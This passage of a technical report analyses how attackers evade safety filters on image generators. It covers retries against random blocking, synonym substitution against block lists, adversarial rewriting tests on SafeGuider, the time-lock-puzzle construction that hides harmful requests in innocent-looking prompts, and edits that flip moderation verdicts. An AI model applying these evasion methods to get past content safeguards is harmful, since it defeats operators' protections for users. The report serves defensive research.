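The formula for random blocking assumes a single attempt. If the filter makes a new random choice each time and retries carry no penalty, an attacker can submit the same prompt until it passes. A word that the filter blocks 90 percent of the time gets through after ten attempts on average, and has a 99 percent chance of getting through within 44. Under these conditions, the operator can deter such an attacker only by blocking the word every time, as a fixed list does.

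The policy with a loss of 55.4 fails even sooner. After one refusal for K, attackers can switch to S3, which always passes. All 100 attackers then get their pictures, and the operator's loss is at least 114.4, including the loss from blocking 144 innocent prompts.

A penalty for every blocked attempt restores some of the deterrence. Suppose the attacker pays c once to compose the prompt and d for each refusal. The filter refuses the prompt q/(1 − q) times on average before it passes, so deterrence requires

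q ≥ (G − c) / (G − c + d).

With a penalty of 5, the filter now has to block S1 64 percent of the time, S2 58 percent and S3 44 percent. It still has to block K 67 percent of the time. The loss from false positives rises from 72.3 to 110.4, which is again worse than having no filter.

The operator could instead make one random choice per word for each account and keep to it, so that resubmitting the same prompt would achieve nothing. At the probabilities for d = 0, the attacker only breaks even on average by trying new substitutes. But each new account gets new random choices, so this works only if accounts are hard to get. Fixing the choices also concentrates the false positives, because an innocent user with an unlucky draw would be refused every time they used the word.

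### Revising the list after each move

Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge that defeats a classifier today would still be useful tomorrow. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, studied a defender who always adapts. They used a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds after seeing the move. The attacker leads by altering the harmful items, and the defender then retrains the classifier in response.

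The attacker knows the defender will respond, so in equilibrium they choose the alteration that is most profitable after that response, not the one that best defeats the current filter. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues give the example of malware that sends spam from other people's computers. A detector flags any computer that sends more than a certain number of emails. The attacker sends fewer emails, but won't go close to zero because that would earn almost nothing. The defender lowers the threshold, but eventually stops because a lower one would flag too many innocent computers.

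One of their simulations closely resembles a block list with a single entry. A sign of spam, such as a forbidden word, appears in 80 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail. Spam makes up 80 percent of all messages, and blocking a legitimate message is three times as bad as missing a spam message. At equilibrium, the spammer removes the sign from about 59 percent of the messages that had it. The filter still blocks every message with the sign, but that now stops only 32.5 percent of spam. If the spammer removed the sign any more often, the filter's best response would be to block everything.

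When blocking a legitimate message is six times as bad, the spammer removes the sign from about 81 percent of the messages that had it, and the defender's best response is to let all mail through. Constant retraining doesn't help, because the information the filter depends on has almost disappeared. In these simulations, the spammer removed the sign much less often only when the penalty for removing it was very heavy.

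Good initial results can therefore be misleading. In another simulation, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compared three features that carried different penalties for the attacker to alter. The feature that separated the two classes best at first, which the attacker could alter without penalty, had the highest error rate at equilibrium, 23 percent. The feature with the lowest error rate at equilibrium, 13 percent, was neither the best at first nor the one with the largest penalty.

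They also applied the model to loan applications from an online lender, altering some of the data to represent bad borrowers. A classifier was right about 90 percent of the time on the original applications. This fell to about 61 percent when simulated applicants could falsify anything for free, and to 72 percent when improving any of five features, including the credit score, cost $500 per step.

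*A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a shorter account of the model by the same researchers, states that neither side would change its strategy in later rounds once they had reached equilibrium, but omits the proof. The filter in the 2004 repeated game never settled, but the attacker in that game responded to the previous round's filter and did not anticipate the next one.

### Fixed and revised lists compared

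Suppose the same order of moves applies in the running example, so that the attackers together choose a word and the operator can list it before any picture gets through. If they chose K, S1 or S2, the operator would list it, because the loss from false positives would be at most 20, compared with 100 from the pictures. It would not list S3, because the loss from false positives would be 200.

| | Best fixed list | List revised after the attackers choose |
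|---|---|---|
| Original costs | no entries, loss 100 | attackers use S3, loss 100 |
| Doubled costs | K, S1 and S2, loss 35 | attackers give up, loss 0 |

At the original costs, revising the list reduces each attacker's gain from 10 to 4 but doesn't reduce the operator's loss. At doubled costs, the attackers give up because S3 costs too much to use and the operator would list anything that costs less. The threat of listing is enough to deter them, so the operator never has to block an innocent prompt.

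This threat is weaker when attackers act independently. Listing K costs the operator 10 in false positives, so it isn't worthwhile until more than 10 attackers use the word. The thresholds for S1 and S2 are 5 and 20. Even at doubled costs, 35 attackers can therefore get through without giving the operator a reason to list anything. The loss is then 35, the same as with the best fixed list.

Real operators also respond late. Microsoft's five-minute delay for a new blocklist term begins only after someone has noticed the problem and chosen the term. But a late revision can still help when a substitute is hard to find. In the earlier example, the attacker lost 60 by searching for a substitute and gained 8 from each picture made with it, so the attacker came out ahead only with the eighth picture. If the operator blocks each substitute after seven pictures, the attackers gain 56, which is less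 than the 60 they lost. The operator has to count pictures across all users, because attackers can share substitutes, and it needs another way to detect that the prompts are harmful.

Revising the list also creates a long-term problem. False positives accumulate if the operator never removes old entries, but attackers can return to words they had abandoned once the operator takes those words off the list.

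### Recent leader-follower models

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) applies a leader-follower game to chatbots. The defender leads by answering, refusing or redirecting a request, and the attacker responds with another prompt. If an exchange makes the model break its safety rules (a jailbreak), the attacker scores 1 and the defender loses 1. Otherwise both score 0.

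These payoffs leave out much of what has mattered so far. They don't penalise the attacker for rewording a prompt or the defender for refusing an innocent one, so a defender who refused everything would get the best possible score.

Han and Zhu define an equilibrium for the whole conversation, but there are too many possible prompts to calculate it in a reasonable time. They define a local version instead, in which a blocked attacker has little chance of succeeding with similar prompts. They don't prove that their defence reaches either equilibrium, and they test it only by simulation.

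The defence keeps a growing list of prompts that caused a jailbreak, along with prompts that would have caused one in its own simulated attacks. It blocks any new prompt whose meaning is close enough to one on the list. In 200 rounds against the language model DeepSeek-V3, the stronger of two automated attackers averaged 79.0 jailbreaks without the defence and 39.4 with it. The weaker attacker's average fell from 54.4 to 13.3. In 100-round tests on four models, the defence reduced the stronger attacker's successes by 20 percent (Llama 3.1) to 62 percent (DeepSeek-V3).

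Han and Zhu interpret the remaining jailbreaks, which were more scattered, as evidence of a local equilibrium. But an attacker who still succeeds 39 times in 200 rounds clearly has moves left that work. They also infer from the small number of blocks that the defence barely affects ordinary use, but they did not measure how many innocent requests it refused.

Majumdar and Chavan's 2026 example of a list that grows by one entry a day also comes from a leader-follower model. It is a mathematical argument, not a simulation, and it doesn't show how quickly a real operator would have to add entries or how many harmless prompts the growing list would block.

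## Do other kinds of filter escape the argument?

A block list that is hidden or revised still checks the spelling of the prompt. Learned filters respond to the prompt's meaning, and image checkers respond to the finished picture, so changing a single word is less likely to get past them. But as long as the rule stays the same, an attacker who knows it still needs only one version of the request that passes and takes less effort than the picture is worth to them.

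### The same inequality for any fixed rule

The proof of the earlier criterion never used the fact that the filter was a list. Let f be any fixed rule, with f(q) = 1 if it blocks the request q and f(q) = 0 if it lets q pass. Then

c_f(p) = the minimum of W(p, q) over all acceptable rewrites q with f(q) = 0,

and an attacker who knows f gets past it exactly when c_f(p) < G. This extension is the report's own. The rule can be a neural network, a language-model judge with fixed settings, or a combination of checks that includes one on the picture.

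Adding an entry to a block list never makes evasion easier, but retraining a learned filter can, because the new version may pass prompts that the old one blocked. Lowering the score at which a learned filter blocks never makes evasion easier either.

A learned filter can still be far better for the operator. In the running example, a list that stopped every attacker also blocked 2,350 innocent prompts, for a loss of 235. Suppose a learned filter blocks every harmful use of K, S1, S2 and S3 but only 2 percent of the innocent uses, or 47 prompts. The attackers' next option is S4, which costs 12, so they give up and the operator loses 4.7. Now suppose the filter misses one unusual phrasing that costs 5. All 100 attackers use it, and the loss is 104.7, which is worse than having no filter. A test on ordinary harmful prompts could give both versions the same score, because it measures how often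 a filter fails and not the lowest cost of getting past it.

### Filters that read the generator's own encoding

To evade a filter that classifies prompts by meaning, an attacker needs a prompt that the filter classifies as harmless but that leads the generator to produce a harmful image. Two recent designs try to reduce this mismatch by basing the filter's decision on the same numbers that guide the generator.

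Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) built *SafeGuider* on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker at the end. They found that the marker's embedding, a row of 768 numbers, contains information from the whole prompt. They trained a small three-layer network to classify these embeddings as safe or unsafe, using 9,275 innocent captions and 10,585 attack prompts, with about a fifth held back for testing. Unlike Latent Guard, the network has no list of concepts.

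The table shows results on two collections that played no part in the training, one of sexual prompts and one of photo captions.

| Filter | Sexual prompts let through | Innocent captions refused |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.0% | 1.00% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 85.0% | 1.25% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| GuardT2I | 25.5% | 47.66% |
| NSFW-T | 25.0% | 35.13% |
| SafeGuider | 5.5% | 0.15% |

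SafeGuider did best on both measures, though the test probably overstates how well it works. All the innocent prompts were captions, while the harmful ones came from attack programs and online communities, so the network may partly have learned to recognise where a prompt came from. The first column also counts some prompts that got past a filter as failures even though they led to no harmful image. Even with no filter, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced nudity for only 60 percent of the sexual prompts.

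When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for tokens to remove until the rest looks safe, then passes that version to the generator instead of refusing the request. This helps people who worded an innocent request carelessly, but it lets more unsafe content through than the table suggests. On the same sexual prompts, the full system removed 83 percent of the nudity that a detector found in the unfiltered pictures, less than it would have removed by refusing every flagged prompt.

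*InGuard*, which Alibaba's researchers published in September 2026, describes a system with three stages. A small network uses the embeddings from the generator's encoder to grade each prompt for pornography, gore and five protected cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts and, for less serious ones, alters the embeddings to weaken the forbidden content. About halfway through generation, a third component estimates what the finished picture will look like and stops the process if the estimate is unsafe.

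The researchers tested the system on 10,000 prompts, most of which a vision-language model had written to describe real images. Some of the innocent prompts were written to fall close to a forbidden category. Across five open image models, the system raised the share of requests that ended safely from between 44 and 57 percent to between 97.9 and 98.8 percent, counting a refusal as safe. The number of unsafe pictures fell by 96 to 98 percent. The system blocked or visibly altered 2.6 to 4.5 percent of innocent requests, compared with 9.3 to 10.6 percent for a conventional prompt classifier followed by an image checker.

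Those last figures leave out requests whose prompts looked risky but whose pictures were safe. Among all requests that would have produced a safe picture, the prompt classifier flagged 35 to 47 percent, although a flag often leads to an altered picture instead of a refusal. The training and test prompts also came from the same process, so the results may not hold for prompts that people write themselves.

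### Testing against attackers who know the filter

The two systems differ most in how their designers tested them. *InGuard* reports no test against attackers who know the system, and leaves adversarial rewriting to future work. It also notes that the stage that alters embeddings depends on a finite set of concepts. Because that set is 34 concepts, part of this learned system is still a fixed list, though of meanings rather than words.

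Qi and colleagues did run such a test, using a simulated attacker with full knowledge of both the generator and the filter. They adapted a published attack program to both produce nudity and get past SafeGuider, and they varied the weight on each goal.

| What the attack program optimised for | Prompts that passed the filter and produced nudity |
|---|---|
| Nudity only | 0.46% |
| Both goals equally | 1.84% |
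| Passing the filter only | 0.98% |

Without the filter, 87 percent of the original prompts produced nudity. When the program's only goal was to get past SafeGuider, 7.3 percent of its prompts passed, but most of those no longer produced anything forbidden, so they were not acceptable to the attacker. This is the best evidence so far that a learned filter can raise c_f(p) instead of just moving the gap elsewhere.

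That evidence still covers only one family of attacks, one old generator and one kind of content. A failed search doesn't prove that no easy rewrite exists, and the malware detectors that Biggio and Roli describe are an example. People may also search better than this program did. The 5.5 percent of sexual prompts that passed SafeGuider in the earlier test came from a collection that predates SafeGuider, so nobody had written them to evade it. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some of the prompts that passed may have produced harmless pictures.

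### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to make a stronger-sounding claim. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, they prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve.

In one such puzzle, n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and the solver has to find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row, and using more computers doesn't help. Someone who knows them can divide the exponent by (p − 1)(q − 1) and use only the remainder. For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 60. The exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer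 is 2⁴ = 16. Squaring ten times gives the same answer with more work. In a real puzzle, the primes are enormous and t can be in the billions.

The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. A language model normally chooses randomly among likely next words, but the attacker uses these digits to make the choices instead. The resulting prompt reads like an innocent one. The target model, which Ball and colleagues built for the purpose, recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

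The theorem rests on three kinds of assumption:

- **Cryptography.** Nobody can solve the puzzle much faster than by repeated squaring. Decades of experience support this, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle.
- **The model.** For any ordinary model, there is an altered one that treats nearly all innocent prompts in the same way but also obeys hidden requests. The innocent prompts must be varied enough to hide them among.
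- **The filter's computing time.** If the model needs about t steps per token, the filter must use far fewer than t^ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a model that took a million steps would be safe only from filters limited to well under a thousand. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that is merely somewhat faster than the model.

Under these assumptions, no such filter can reliably tell the hidden requests from innocent prompts, so it must either let nearly all the hidden requests through or refuse innocent users too. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee its safety. They extend the result to filters that edit prompts instead of refusing them, if a suitable watermark (a hidden statistical signal in text) can survive the edits.

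Unlike the cost argument, this theorem establishes that certain models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that theirs may be contrived. An ordinary image generator doesn't solve puzzles hidden in its prompts, so the construction doesn't give an attacker a way past a deployed service's filter. The theorem also concerns filters much weaker than the model, whereas a filter loses when c_f(p) < G even if it has unlimited computing power. Finally, the theorem doesn't measure the cost of rewording a prompt on any existing system, and that cost decides whether a real attacker succeeds.

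The theorem is closer to the earlier lower bound on a filter's errors. In that bound, no filter could separate attackers from innocent users because both sent exactly the same text. The theorem allows for a difference, but the filter doesn't have enough time to find it. SafeGuider and InGuard read the generator's embeddings, which gives them some access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues consider such access necessary for safety, but it doesn't give the two systems' prompt classifiers time to repeat the generator's whole computation.

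### Checking the picture

An image checker seems harder to evade than a prompt filter, because the attacker can change the words but still wants the same picture. If that picture must contain something forbidden, the forbidden content is a conserved feature, like the component a malicious file needs to run. Removing enough of it to pass the checker should also remove most of what the attacker wanted. If a picture worth 10 to the attacker has to become so tame that it is worth only 2, the attacker loses 8, not counting effort.

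For this to work, the checker must cover the forbidden subject and recognise it in every form the attacker would accept. The harm must also be visible in the picture, which isn't true of a forged record that looks exactly like a genuine one. Finally, the check must run where the attacker can't switch it off.

Other kinds of filter often have poor coverage. According to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), Stable Diffusion's safety filter flags any picture whose embedding lies close to at least one of 17 chosen concepts, so it also relies on a fixed list. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it did reasonably well on the sexual content it was built to catch, letting through 7 percent of one attack collection's sexual prompts, but it let through 94 percent of the violent ones. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two other common checkers miss categories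 such as propaganda and self-harm. The paper instead uses a vision-language model with ten categories.

Checkers often classify pictures differently from people, even for the kind of content they are meant to detect. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) had two people label 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settle their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's checker matched their labels on 59.0 percent of the pictures, a second checker on 73.5 percent, and a third on 89.2 percent.

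*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) weakens the premise that hiding the content from the checker also spoils it for the attacker. The researchers tested the commercial image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google on 1,000 pictures from a pornography dataset, and the services flagged 91 to 99 percent of them. The researchers then applied simple edits that required no knowledge of the services and left the content recognisable. One type of edit, limited in how much it could change the picture, reversed 30 percent of OpenAI's "unsafe" verdicts, 32 percent of Google's and 46 percent of Amazon's. On a second collection, tested only with OpenAI's service, verdicts on self-harm were the easiest to reverse and those on violence the hardest.

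These results show that a checker can stop recognising a picture well before a person does, but not that a prompt can exploit this. Alecci and colleagues edited existing pictures before submitting them, as someone posting to a social network could. A user of an image service can't edit the picture between generation and the check, so they would have to get the generator to produce a suitable version, and none of these tests measured how hard that would be. The theoretical advantage of image checkers may therefore be real, but its size is unknown.

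Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It applies when harm is itself hard to detect, as it might be in a complicated business plan. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on pictures whose harm a person can see at a glance.

### What a second check adds

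Suppose a service uses both a prompt filter, with evasion cost c₁(p), and an image checker, with evasion cost c₂(p). The attacker now needs a single rewrite that passes both. Every such rewrite passes each check separately, so the cheapest one costs at least as much as the more expensive of the two evasions:

c₁₂(p) ≥ the larger of c₁(p) and c₂(p).

How much a second check adds to the attacker's cost depends on whether one trick beats both checks. In the running example, suppose the list contains K and S1, so the attacker's next option is S2 at a cost of 3. Suppose also that the image checker passes only the tame version of the picture, and that accepting this version costs the attacker 8. Either check alone would fail, because both costs are below 10. If the attacker has to use S2 and also accept the tame picture, the total cost is 11 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. But if one vague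 description avoids the listed words and produces the tame picture at a total cost of 8, the second check raises the attacker's cost from 3 to 8 and the attack is still worthwhile.

The published tests suggest that real filters miss many of the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues combined four filters, which together let through 8.9 percent of the risky prompts, not much less than the word list alone. If the four had erred independently, they would have let through about 2 percent, by this report's calculation from the published averages. Combining the filters made them more robust under attack, but some attacks still succeeded.

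Checks with different weaknesses should therefore help more than several similar ones. In tests by Alecci and colleagues, one edit reversed 44 percent of Amazon's verdicts but only 6 percent of Google's and 8 percent of OpenAI's, so a second service would probably have caught many of the pictures Amazon's missed. The researchers recommend using such services only as part of a layered system.

Some unsafe pictures get through however many layers of defence there are. *DiSCO* (2026) calls these "residual adversarial outputs" and adds another layer to reduce them. It uses a few examples of a system's own safe and unsafe pictures to steer new prompts towards safe pictures. This made systems safer against every attack tested, whether or not they already had other defences, so the existing defences had missed some unsafe pictures.

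Each layer can also add false positives. If one check wrongly blocks 5 percent of innocent requests and another blocks 3 percent, together they block between 5 and 8 percent. The total is lowest when they block the same innocent requests, but two checks that similar are also likely to miss the same attacks.
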